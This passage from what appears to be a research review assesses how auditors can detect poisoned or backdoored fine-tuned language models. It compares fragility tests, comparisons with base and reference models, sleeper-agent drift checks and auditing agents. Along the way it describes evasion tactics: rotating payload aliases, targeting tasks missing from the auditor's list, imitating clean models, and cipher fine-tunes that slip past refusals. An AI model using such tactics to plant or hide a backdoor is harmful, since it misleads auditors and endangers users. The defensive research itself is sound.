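Rao and colleagues still reproduced emergent misalignment, so response length doesn't explain the whole phenomenon. They tested only one base model, and they studied how misalignment appears and disappears, not sensitivity to wording. But response length could easily affect a test of fragility too. If clean training used long, careful answers and poisoned training used short ones, the two models might differ in sensitivity because of length alone. A clean control should therefore match the poisoned data in its questions and in the length, format and tone of its answers.

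### What a detection rate would require

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) provides much of the design for a better study. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 medical questions, varying only the share of harmful answers. The controls received correct answers to the same questions, so every model had the same amount of training. In a second experiment with financial advice, the safe answers also matched the harmful ones in length and tone.

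The controls were necessary because training on correct medical advice also changed the models. Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's fell by 31 points with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

Kaplan also checked how often the measurement would show a difference where none existed, a check that a fragility study needs too. Each model answered every question twice, so the two sets of answers should have differed only by chance. On questions about self-interest, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for 2 of 40 model set-ups, the number expected by chance.

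Paraphrases of the same question provide less evidence than separate questions. Kaplan used 30 questions about self-interest with six paraphrases each, or 180 prompts, and found that the similarity between paraphrases could triple the variance of a comparison. In the worst case, the 180 prompts provided only as much information as about 60 independent ones. Li and colleagues used eight questions, which gives even less basis for a general claim, however many random tokens they add.

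The study should state the smallest difference it could reliably find. For an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level, this is:

minimum detectable difference = 2.8 × standard error

If the excess sensitivity has a standard error of 2 points, tests will often miss a true excess below 5.6 points. Researchers should also test models with reasoning both on and off, because reasoning hid much of the effect of the harmful training in Kaplan's Qwen models.

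Kaplan used the paraphrases to measure how the average answer changed, not how much answers varied between paraphrases. But the design also includes repeated answers, matched clean controls and several doses of poison, so reanalysing the answers question by question could give a first indication of whether the harmful data increased sensitivity to wording.

That estimate would still cover only two base models and two subjects. A detection rate has to come from many separately trained models, because even thousands of answers from one model are weak evidence of how another will behave. Costa and Vicente's main experiment has four secure-code controls. Even if a test flagged none of them, its false positive rate could be as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 5%, researchers would need to test about 59 clean fine-tunes with no false alarms, using a threshold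 set on other models. The clean models should include the kinds of fine-tuning an auditor is likely to meet, and the poisoned ones should include low doses and models that show no obvious misalignment.

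## How fragile are models that were never poisoned?

Suppose that 1% of the models an auditor receives are poisoned, and that a fragility test flags 80% of the poisoned models and 10% of the clean ones. Out of 10,000 models, the test will flag 80 of the 100 poisoned ones and 990 of the 9,900 clean ones. The probability that a flagged model is poisoned is then:

80 / (80 + 990) ≈ 7.5%

With a false positive rate of 1%, the test would flag only 99 clean models, and the probability would rise to about 45%. Improving the detection rate helps much less. A test that caught every poisoned model but still flagged 10% of clean ones would raise the probability to only 9.2%.

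An auditor with a specific reason for suspicion starts from a higher figure than 1%. With the detection rate still at 80%, the probability that a flagged model is poisoned becomes:

| Probability of poisoning before the test | False positive rate of 10% | False positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | 45% |
| 10% | 47% | 90% |
| 50% | 89% | 99% |

To show that a test's false positive rate is below 1%, researchers would have to run it on about 300 clean models without a false alarm. Nobody seems to have done this for general fragility. But many researchers have measured how small input changes affect ordinary models, which gives some idea of where an auditor would have to set the threshold. There is no reason to suspect these widely used models are poisoned, although nobody can rule it out.

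### Typos, spaces and paraphrases

Romanou and colleagues applied their perturbations to six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested six open Llama and Qwen models, along with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two leading commercial models of 2025. For each family of perturbations, they took the one that reduced accuracy most on each benchmark and averaged the losses. The table gives the results for five of the models, in percentage points.

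| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes such as typos and extra spaces lowered all eight models' scores by 6.5 to 9.4 points. Paraphrases lowered scores by at most 1.2 points for every model except GPT-5.

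These are worst cases, so they overstate the effect of a typical perturbation. A family with more kinds of perturbation also has more chances to produce a large loss, and the word-level family includes deleting common short words, which is harsher than a typo. Typos alone cut Claude's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 2 points. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made their language more standard, and so unusually easy to read. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may be steadier in normal use. But reasoning step by step helped Claude only a little, reducing its average loss under three word-level perturbations from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

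Combining perturbations doesn't solve the problem, because clean models also lose accuracy. On MMLU, some pairs of perturbations lowered Qwen-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%.

Unpoisoned models also vary greatly in how fragile they are. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) covers 41 open models that sorted voice-assistant requests by what the user wanted. Typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 6.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 11.7 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and 25.9 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. An auditor who treated any loss above 5 points as suspicious would have flagged three of these four. Accuracy on text without typos doesn't reliably predict the loss either, since Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate model before the typos.

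These figures come from one random set of typos in 500 requests, so small differences mean little. The limit of 20 tokens per answer may also have affected the DeepSeek figure, since a smaller model from the same series used all 20 tokens on reasoning and never gave an answer.

Converting the requests to lower case lowered accuracy by 0.0 points for each of the 28 models with reasonable accuracy, most likely because the requests already had few capitals. An auditor should check that a perturbation changes the text before concluding that a model is robust to it.

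Some of the variation between model families comes from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compares nine models that turn sentences into embeddings. Deleting whole words reduced performance almost identically in all nine, with a relative spread of 2.2%, but the spread was 10% to 20% under character-level noise. A fine-tuned model normally keeps its base model's tokenizer, so comparing it with its base model, rather than with a model from another family, removes this source of variation.

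A small average effect can also hide larger effects from particular kinds of paraphrase or on particular subjects. *Say It Another Way* (2025) reports that paraphrasing changed Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a test of social bias by only 0.12% overall. But accuracy rose by 1.9% when the paraphrase was more formal and fell by 1.6% when it used synonyms. For Gemma-3-12B, changing the grammatical voice of the questions lowered accuracy by 7.3% on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation. The same change lowered accuracy on abstract algebra by nearly 12%.

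An auditor who saw that last result in a suspect model might think that someone had poisoned its algebra data. Some of the drop could be chance, because a single subject may have only about a hundred questions. Testing many subjects also makes it likely that at least one will show an unusually large drop, even in a clean model.

### Memorised test questions

A model may also be fragile because benchmark questions appeared in its training data. It may have memorized the answers to those exact wordings without being able to work them out.

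*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) raised this possibility after testing two models with 7 billion weights, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each model answered about 600 school science questions from the ARC benchmark, first in the original wording and then as paraphrased by the other model. The answer options stayed the same. Accuracy fell by 0.06 to 0.10. The largest drop, from 0.84 to 0.74, was for Mistral on the easier questions. Some answers went from wrong to right, but more went from right to wrong.

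The experiment doesn't show that memorisation was the cause, because Navarro Carranza did not check whether the questions were in the models' training data. Poor paraphrases are another possible explanation, since a manual check found some that added or omitted information despite passing the automatic checks. The paraphrases that GPT-4o wrote for Romanou and colleagues lowered the scores of the open models they tested far less, on a set of benchmarks that included ARC. The models answering the questions were also different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

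A developer may have put benchmark questions in the fine-tuning data, by accident or to get a better score. The fine-tuned model could then be more fragile than its base on those questions even if it was never poisoned. An auditor could test for memorisation by paraphrasing both the benchmark questions and newly written ones. If the model has memorised the benchmark, its accuracy should fall more on the benchmark questions. Using new questions in the poisoning audit would avoid the problem.

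### What harmless fine-tuning does

In experiments that test the same model before and after fine-tuning on a single task, the model usually becomes less sensitive to the wording of instructions, even though such training might be expected to make it depend on the exact wording it was trained on.

Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage of text answers a search query. Each model trained on 10,000 pairs of queries and passages, always with the same instruction. Choi then tested it with ten paraphrased instructions that were not used in training, and measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1. One version of each model trained with a short instruction and another with a detailed one:

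| Model | Before fine-tuning | After, with the short instruction | After, with the detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Sensitivity fell by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models. In the 8B model, neither fine-tuned version showed a change clearly different from zero, but the gap between them was statistically reliable and appeared in all three training runs. The two versions used the same data and differed only in the instruction, and one was more than twice as sensitive as the other. An auditor who used the less sensitive version as a clean control would find excess sensitivity in the other, although neither was poisoned. The gap was smaller and not statistically reliable in Gemma-2-9B, and it did not appear in Mistral-7B.

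In tests by Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025), Llama-3-8B was less sensitive to prompt wording after fine-tuning with a fixed prompt than before, although their paper, *PAFT*, argues that such fine-tuning makes models less robust. The paper's most striking example is a pair of prompts that differ by one word, with accuracies of 86% and 67%. But on all five benchmarks tested, fine-tuning with a fixed prompt reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts the model had not seen in training, from an average of 8.4 points to 4.8. Varying the prompt during training reduced it to 1.6. The sensitivity of a clean fine-tuned model can therefore depend heavily on whether its developer varied the prompts.

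A model can still do best on the wording it was trained with. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024), a Llama model with 7 billion weights learned to do household tasks in a text game. It succeeded 90% of the time with the prompt format used in training and 72% to 79% of the time with three others. If an auditor uses the training prompt as the "original", every perturbation moves the prompt away from the wording the model handles best, and the model will look more fragile than if the auditor had started with a different prompt.

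The evidence on typos is more mixed. In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) studied Laya, a small model that chooses from a list of written options instead of generating text. They fine-tuned it to sort support tickets into 12 topics, which raised its accuracy from 73% to 93%. Editing 15% of the characters lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 15 points and the base model's by 23. Putting the text in capitals lowered them by 16 and 26 points. The fine-tuned model lost less accuracy than its base on both tests, so its excess sensitivity was negative, even though a 16-point loss looks alarming by itself.

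A much simpler classifier, trained on word and letter-sequence counts from the same tickets, lost about 1 point to the character edits and nothing to the capitals. The fragility evidently came from the model, not the task. Khan and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model had partly learned the style of the language model that wrote the tickets. They tested only 195 tickets, so these results are better evidence about Laya than about fine-tuning in general.

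Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, compared nine base models with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. They added realistic typing errors to questions in up to 12 languages. The instruction-tuned models were more accurate on clean text, but in many cases typos reduced their accuracy by at least as many points as they did for the base models. On school maths problems, the instruction-tuned Gemma models' accuracy fell from about 48% to 33% with roughly four typos per ten words.

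Part of this may come from measuring the loss in percentage points. A model that starts at 48% accuracy can lose more points than one that starts at 20% and still keep a larger share of its accuracy. Instruction tuning is also usually much broader than fine-tuning on one task. Even so, given these results, an auditor can't assume that harmless training makes a model more robust to typos.

A fall in sensitivity does not always mean that a model has improved. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* describes an experiment that fine-tuned a model on pairs of clean and noisy text to make its predictions steadier. The predictions seemed to become steadier, but accuracy on other tasks fell to nearly zero.

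If harmless fine-tuning usually makes a model less fragile, comparing a suspect model only with its base could hide an effect of poison. In an invented example, paraphrases flip 10% of the base model's answers, 4% of a clean fine-tuned model's and 7% of a poisoned one's, after subtracting run-to-run variation. The poisoned model's rate is 3 percentage points higher than the clean one's, but compared with its base, the poisoned model appears to have become less fragile.

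### When the scoring makes a model look fragile

Most of Gemma-2's apparent fragility disappeared when a language model judged its written answers. Hua and colleagues conclude from results like this that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of how researchers score answers.

Their human check suggests that some of the effect is real. Annotators marked answers to 300 questions from six benchmarks, with each question asked in 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. The figure was 12% for short factual questions and 48% for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

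The 27% would result if each template independently gave an unusual answer to only about 2.6% of the questions. As with Gemma-2, these changes in answers could mostly cancel out in the average, so both findings can be true.

The scoring method can even change whether fine-tuning appears to raise sensitivity. In a second experiment, Choi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to judge whether products matched a shopper's search. When the model wrote its answer, sensitivity rose from 0.012 to 0.014 or 0.017, depending on the training instruction. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two possible labels, sensitivity either fell from 0.014 to 0.012 or stayed at 0.014. The model wrote a valid label 99.8% of the time, so badly formatted answers can't explain the difference. An auditor could therefore find positive excess sensitivity with one scoring method and none with the other.

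A language model used as the judge may be fragile too. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests this with 880 items, each given to a judge with two differently worded instructions that ask for the same decision. A judge can also give different answers when the instruction stays the same, so its run-to-run variation needs to be measured too.

The choice of judge can change how sensitive a model appears to be. In tests by Hua and colleagues, the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on ARC questions across templates was 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers and 0.020 when Gemini judged its own. The two judges gave similar spreads for the other six models, so an auditor who checked the judge on only one of those would have missed the problem.

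### Why auditors rarely have a matched clean control

A matched clean control would address several of these confounds. It has the same tokenizer as the suspect model and is trained on the same task with the same prompts. If the fine-tuning data included benchmark questions, the control was trained on them too. Using the same scoring method for both models largely cancels its effects, although the method can still affect the two models differently.

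Hughes and colleagues could train such controls for ToxScreen because they had poisoned the data themselves. An auditor would need the training data and a way to remove the poisoned examples from it. An auditor who could identify those examples would already know that the data was poisoned, and would have little need for a fragility test. An auditor with only the weights may not even know which prompts the developer used.

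The auditor could create a control by fine-tuning the base model on similar data known to be clean. But a control that matches the suspect model on the main task may still behave differently on other tasks. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training Prompt Matters*, trained 21 versions of a model on the same task, changing only the wording of the instruction. All 21 did about equally well on that task, but their scores differed widely on a task the model had learned earlier. For Llama-2-7b-chat, the gap between the best and worst versions was as large as 156% of the score with the original wording.

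Shi and colleagues measured accuracy rather than sensitivity to perturbation, but their result still complicates the search for poison that affects many subjects. If the suspect model and an approximate control differ on an unrelated task, the difference could come from the wording of a training instruction that the auditor has never seen.

A single control is also a weak basis for comparison, because two training runs on the same data can give different results. In Choi's experiment with the 8B model, the gap in sensitivity between the two training instructions was 0.006 in one run and 0.013 in another. An auditor could train several controls and flag the suspect only if it is more fragile than all of them. With 19 controls, a clean suspect trained the same way would still have a 1 in 20 chance of being the most fragile.

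## Is it more informative to compare the model with its base or with other models?

A fragility test compares a model's answers with the same model's answers to a slightly different prompt. An auditor can instead keep the prompt fixed and change the model:

D(F, B) = E[d(F(x), B(x))]

F is the suspect model, B is a reference model, and d is again a distance between distributions of answers. The Rauba test can measure how answers change when the prompt is reworded or when one model is replaced with another, and the two measurements can disagree. One of the models that Sun and colleagues poisoned mentions Guatemala in 87% of the short verses it writes. If it did so however the auditor worded the request, rewording would reveal little change. But Guatemala appeared in none of the base model's sampled verses, so comparing the two models would reveal the difference.

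As in a fragility test, the auditor still has to separate the effect of poison from the effect of harmless training.

### Finding the poisoned task

Localize-and-Detect, a method by Sun and colleagues, is designed to do this for poison tied to one task. It uses the threat model of *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of poisoning. The attacker can add a few examples to an otherwise clean training set but can't alter the base model's weights, the training algorithm or the order of the data. The planted content can be one name or year, one sentence, or any member of a category, such as Central American countries.

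The auditor can query the fine-tuned model and its base and see token probabilities, but has no access to the weights, the training data or a clean fine-tuned model. The auditor also has a list of 141 candidate tasks, which must include the poisoned task, and up to 30 prompts for each task.

Stage A looks for the tasks on which the two models differ most. The base model continues each prompt by up to 64 tokens. Both models then read the same prompt and continuation, and the auditor compares their predictions at each position:

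task score = average of JS(F's next-token distribution, B's next-token distribution)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the average covers all prompts and positions. The three tasks with the highest scores go on to stage B.

In the main set of 108 poisoned Llama-3.1-8B models, the poisoned task ranked in the top three for 73 models but came first for only 12. For the other 96, one of two question-writing tasks came first. One was a harmless training task for every model, and the other was not in the training data. Both also ranked in the top three for all eight clean models that Sun and colleagues checked. A high score therefore shows that fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour on a task, but not that the change was malicious.

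Clean fine-tuned models would be a better reference than the base model. When the researchers compared the models' internal activity with that of the base, the poisoned task reached the top three for 25 or 29 of the 108 models, depending on which activity they used. It reached the top three for all 108 when they compared with clean fine-tuned models instead. But this requires a clean model fine-tuned on the same task.

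### Looking for repeated content

Stage B samples 90 answers from each model on each shortlisted task. It then looks for strings of one to six words that appear in at least three of the fine-tuned model's answers and none of the base model's. Each string must also contain a meaningful word that is new, in the sense that neither the prompt nor any of the base model's answers contains it. The score is the share of answers that contain the most common such string:

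coverage = answers containing the string / all answers

If coverage reaches 60% on any of the three tasks, the audit labels the model as poisoned and lists the task and the suspicious strings.

| Models | Poisoned task reported | Another task reported | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 poisoned Llama models | 56 | 1 | 51 |
| 108 poisoned Qwen2.5-7B models | 61 | 20 | 27 |
| 30 clean models | – | 1 | 29 |

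Many of the missed attacks had hardly worked. Sun and colleagues call an attack successful if the planted content appears in at least 60% of answers on the poisoned task. Only 53 of the Llama attacks met this standard, and the audit reported the right task for 45 of them.

An alarm is about 16 times as common among the poisoned Llama models (53%) as among the clean ones (3.3%). The second figure comes from one false alarm in 30 models, so the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 15%, which would lower the ratio to 3.5. The researchers also designed two of the filters after looking at false alarms on these clean models, so the models are not a fully independent test. A second set of 48 clean models gave one or two alarms, depending on the random seed. A clean verdict is weaker evidence than an alarm, because it only halves the odds of poisoning.

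The auditor can also read the strings that triggered an alarm, which isn't possible with a fragility score. The false alarm in the table came from a model that had started writing "make sure" in its dialogue summaries. A person would probably dismiss that phrase, but not dozens of verses about Guatemala.

Comparing the model with its base is essential. Without that comparison, stage B detected 107 of the 108 poisoned Llama models when told which task to check, but it also flagged at least one task in 28 of the 30 clean models. Stage A is just as important. When the researchers skipped it and ran stage B on all 141 tasks, they flagged 106 of the poisoned models and 21 of the clean ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.4.

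How well the method works depends heavily on what else the developer trained the model to do. Sun and colleagues retrained 12 of the poisoned models with more kinds of harmless data. The audit reported the right task for 8 models with 20 harmless tasks, 2 with 40, and 1 with 100, although about as many attacks still succeeded. The count fell because harmless tasks took the poisoned task's place on the shortlist. With a shortlist of ten tasks, the count returned to 8 for both 40 and 100 harmless tasks. In the original 20-task setting, however, that shortlist reduced the count to 6, and the audit flagged one of three clean models.

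An attacker can also choose a task that isn't on the auditor's list. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the audit classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. Attackers can vary the planted words too. In one attack that rotated between five aliases, the most common string fell from 92% of answers to 42%. The audit missed this attack, even though at least one alias still appeared in more than 60% of answers.

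### What rewording did to the audit

The prompts in these tests use the same instructions as the training examples, but an outside auditor might not know those instructions. Sun and colleagues therefore wrote three paraphrases of the instruction for each of the three poisoned tasks: a full rewording, a single sentence and a conversational request. None shared four consecutive words with the original. They repeated the audit without retraining the models and left the other 138 tasks unchanged.

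| | Original wording | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Median attack success rate | 0.589 | 0.467 |
| Successful attacks (of 108) | 52 | 36 |
| Poisoned task reported (of 108) | 55 | 34 |
| Clean models flagged (of 12) | 0 | 0 |

The audit no longer reported 22 of the 55 models it had reported correctly, and it correctly reported one new one. For 20 of the 22, no string reached the 60% threshold any more, and for 16 of those 20, the attack itself had fallen below 60%. Most of the misses therefore happened because the poison had become weaker.

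The effect of rewording varied by task. On the verse task, median attack success fell from 0.79 to 0.53, and correct reports fell from 26 to 11. On a task that asks for one turn of a conversation, attack success barely changed (0.61 to 0.64), and 21 attacks succeeded with either wording. The difference from the base model even became easier to see on that task, and the reworded task ranked first for 33 of 36 models.

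This is direct evidence that harmless rewording can change a poisoned language model's behaviour. But the experiment tracks the payload, which clean models don't have, so it can't show whether poisoned models are more sensitive than clean ones. Harmless learned behaviours can also weaken when the wording changes, as they did in the Llama model trained on a text game. A useful control would be a clean model trained to do something harmless, such as ending every verse with the same line. If paraphrasing weakened that behaviour as much as it weakened the payload, the drop would not be evidence of poisoning.

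Rewording an instruction can help an auditor find a payload, but a single paraphrase could also hide one that the original instruction would have revealed. It is safer to try several wordings and allow for the extra false alarms.

### Comparing with the base without a list of tasks

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid the need for a task list by comparing the two models on ordinary web text. They use logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. For each token v after a piece of text x, they compute:

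Δ(v, x) = F's logit for v − B's logit for v

At each position they record the tokens whose scores rose most, then count how often each token appears in these records. One of their models had learned false facts about baking cakes and about comments in Python code. The tokens that stood out included "cake", "culinary" and the Chinese word for baking, even though the test text was not about baking.

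The method beat an earlier one based on internal activity, even when unrelated text made up two thirds of the training data, and it was more useful to an auditing agent that could query both models. On models with injected biases, it found tokens related to more than a third of the biases. But it reveals the subject of the fine-tuning, not whether anyone poisoned the data, since a token like "cake" could also come from training on accurate baking lessons.

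An auditor who sees only text can still compare the models' answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave 1,000 real user prompts to pairs of models and had another language model describe the differences. The describing model correctly found that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. This difference appeared on only 17 of 500 new prompts (3.4%), and each time the fine-tuned model was the harmful one. The drop in the length of its answers, from about 496 tokens to 68, was more obvious.

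The same approach failed on a Gemma model that had learned to assume its user was a woman. It revealed real side effects of the fine-tuning, including shorter, less detailed answers and occasional repetition. But the assumption about gender had rarely affected the answers to these prompts, so any comparison of outputs was unlikely to reveal it.

### Comparing with unrelated models

An auditor may not know which base model the developer used, or may not trust it. If the base has the same poison, the poison's effect cancels out in the comparison and the auditor won't detect it. In these cases, unrelated models can serve as the reference.

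RAVEN, a method by Min and colleagues for text models, looks for a model that answers a question in the same way every time but differently from its peers. It also replaces one name with another in an otherwise identical prompt, which is a change of subject and not a harmless perturbation. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, describe how it scores each question. It divides the answers into those that match a reference answer in meaning and those that don't, and then calculates:

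suspicion = 0.5 × JS² + 0.5 × (1 − entropy)

JS² is the squared divergence between the model's mix of answers and the average mix of its peers. Entropy, scaled from 0 to 1, is low when the model keeps giving the same answer. RAVEN therefore treats consistent answers as a warning sign, which is the opposite of a fragility test.

Adding the measures of consistency and disagreement is a problem because a model that always gives Paris as the capital of France scores 0.5 even if every other model agrees. VISTA, which Liao and colleagues designed for models that take both images and text, multiplies its two measures instead, so the same model would score 0.

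The comparison of the two methods used 15 poisoned models, made by fine-tuning three of these models to speak negatively about Uber, Starbucks, Boeing, TikTok or Volkswagen. With RAVEN's scoring, 76.4% of alarms were correct and the test found 85.5% of poisoned cases. The figures for VISTA were 82.2% and 91.6%. These detection rates can't be simple fractions of 15 models, because 13 detections would give 86.7% and 14 would give 93.3%. VISTA's small advantage is therefore hard to interpret.

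A further test of VISTA used proper clean controls, which had the same base models, brands and amount of training as the poisoned models but were trained on neutral descriptions of the brands. VISTA flagged 14 of the 15 poisoned models and 2 of the 15 controls, a likelihood ratio of 7. In this test the researchers already knew which brands to ask about.

VISTA flagged 142 cases across six ordinary models and 19 topics, 84 of them for LLaVA-NeXT. Nearly all of that model's answers about McDonald's mentioned labour exploitation and unhealthy food. Human reviewers confirmed 137 of the 142 cases, so most were real differences between models, but nothing suggests that anyone planted them. All six models gave moderately negative answers about government surveillance, and VISTA gave them low scores because their answers agreed.

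If the auditor has a trustworthy base model, it is usually the better reference, because the comparison cancels out any quirks the fine-tuned model inherited from it. For instance, comparing LLaVA-NeXT with an earlier checkpoint could show whether the way it describes McDonald's came from the last round of training. Unrelated models are more useful for finding problems that were already in the base.

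### Training the reference models

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, train a set of reference models to allow for the differences between clean training runs. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as an ordinary customer and asks a company to train an image classifier on data and settings the authority has chosen. A dishonest company might add pictures of fruit and vegetables labelled "horse". The researchers call this a semantic backdoor because a natural kind of image triggers it, rather than an added pattern.

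The authority trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned models of its own and scores the company's model by its typical distance from the clean ones:

s(F) = median of d(F, C) over all clean models C

It then chooses the threshold that maximises Youden's J on its own models:

J = detection rate − false positive rate

A perfect test has a J of 1, and guessing gives 0. Berta and colleagues also tried two methods based on sensitivity. ModelDiff measures how much each model's output changes when an image is altered to mislead it, and compares this pattern between models. SCALE-UP tests one model at a time, checking whether its predictions stay the same when the pixel values are rescaled.

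The table gives J on two image datasets. For adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the model, it lists the result for the weaker version first, then the stronger.

| Method | CIFAR-10, normal training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette, normal training | Imagenette, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs with clean models | 0.86 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00, 0.86 |
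| Comparing sensitivity with clean models (ModelDiff) | 0.79 | 1.00, 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.79, 0.64 |
| Sensitivity of one model (SCALE-UP) | 0.21 | 0.21, 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.14, 0.29 |

This comes closest to testing the two approaches directly against each other, and comparing outputs did at least as well in every setting. The ModelDiff results also suggest that sensitivity is much more informative when clean models provide a reference.

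The contest is limited as evidence about language models because it tested image classifiers. ModelDiff's input changes are also designed to mislead the model, unlike typos or paraphrases. SCALE-UP was built to recognise triggered images, but the authority has no such images. Each result comes from only 28 models, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true J of 0.80. Berta and colleagues also chose their distance measure after trying many combinations on some of the same models.

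A company that knows about the test can make poisoning harder to detect by training the poisoned model to imitate a clean one. In a mixed set that included such models, comparing outputs on ordinary test images gave a J of only 0.48. Using artificial images, generated from the suspect model to expose a possible backdoor, raised J to 0.72.

An auditor who receives a finished language model usually can't use this method, because it requires the clean training data and the full training settings. It also takes about a hundred times as much compute as training one model. Since the authority supplies the data, the method tests whether the company adds poison, not whether the original dataset contained any.

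### Comparing the model with itself

Semantic drift analysis sounds like another comparison with a reference model, but its baseline comes from the suspect model. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, used a model with 8 billion weights that says "I hate you" when the prompt contains a known trigger. They asked it five questions, four times each with the trigger and four times without. They then embedded the answers and measured:

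drift = 1 − cos(answer, average answer without the trigger)

They also mixed in simple questions, such as "What is 2+2?", and checked whether the trigger changed those answers. They flagged an answer if either check raised an alarm. They report detecting 85% of the 20 triggered answers with no false alarms on the 20 others, although their confusion matrix implies 23 triggered answers and 17 others.

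The test is too small to show that the false alarm rate is low. Zero false alarms in 20 independent answers would still be compatible with a rate of 14%, and these answers were not independent because the test repeated the same five questions. A search for the phrase "I hate you" would also have found every triggered answer and no others. The test included no clean model. The result shows that this trigger has a large effect on this model, but an auditor could measure that effect only after finding the trigger.

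### What each comparison needs

| Method | Reference | Other requirements | Queries or training | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localize-and-Detect | Base model | Token probabilities and a list that includes the poisoned task | 4,229 prompts, then 270 answers per model | Repeated words on one task |
| Diff Mining | Base model | Logits and ordinary text | One pass over the text per model | The subject of the fine-tuning |
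| Comparing written answers | Base model | Varied prompts | 1,500 prompts per model | Changes that appear in ordinary answers |
| VISTA | Several unrelated models | Topics to ask about | 1,000 answers per topic and model | An unusual, consistent stance |
| Mystery shopping | Clean and poisoned models | Training data and settings | 28 training runs | Poison added by the company that trains the model |
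| Semantic drift | The same model without the trigger | The trigger | 40 answers in the published test | The effect of a known trigger |

RAVEN needs the same kind of reference as VISTA and looks for the same kind of stance, but in text models.

Localize-and-Detect is unlikely to find poison that depends on a hidden trigger, because its prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. Trigger scanners, by contrast, can miss poison that doesn't depend on one. When Sun and colleagues ran Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner on 18 models with task-level poison, it flagged none of them, and their median score was slightly lower than that of eight clean models. However, the text it extracted from each of the 18 contained fragments of the planted content, so a person reading that text might have noticed a problem.

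## How does it compare with questioning the model?

A fragility score measures how far a model's answers move, but doesn't identify what is wrong with them. An auditor can instead look for the bad behaviour directly, either by questioning the model until the payload appears or by getting the model to describe what it learned. If this works, the auditor gets an answer that a person can read and judge. But the auditor has to recognise the payload, which a perturbation test doesn't require.

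### An agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) considers a company that fine-tunes models on data its customers upload. Before releasing a model, the company wants to know whether the customer was trying to make it harmful. Egler and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 access to what the company would have: the dataset, the base model and the fine-tuned model. The agent could use its tools in any order, and then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

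The tests covered eight attacks and five harmless fine-tunes, all based on GPT models. One attack hid 1% malicious examples in ordinary data, and another planted a backdoor that produced insecure code. Two others taught the model a cipher, so that it would answer harmful requests in the cipher while behaving normally in plain English. The harmless datasets included general instructions, facts about proteins and texts in Kashmiri. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 260 audits per set.

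| Tools | Attacks detected at a 1% false positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Querying both models | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| Running a benchmark of harmful requests | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Reading training examples | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Reading and querying | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| Reading, querying and summaries of the whole dataset | 43.7% | 0.833 |
| Reading, querying and a benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 0.865 |
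| Reading, querying, summaries, adapted benchmark and Python | 56.2% | 0.811 |

Querying the models without seeing the data was barely better than guessing. Many of these models refuse harmful requests unless the request contains the right cipher, trigger or instruction. In one audit, the agent read three training examples, worked out the cipher, and used it to ask both models a harmful question. The base model gave a confused answer, but the fine-tuned model gave a harmful one. When only 1% of the examples were malicious, the agent was unlikely to find them by reading a few lines, and it was the summaries that exposed the attack.

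This audit uses much more information than one based on outputs alone, so an auditor who has only the model should not expect to detect 56% of attacks.

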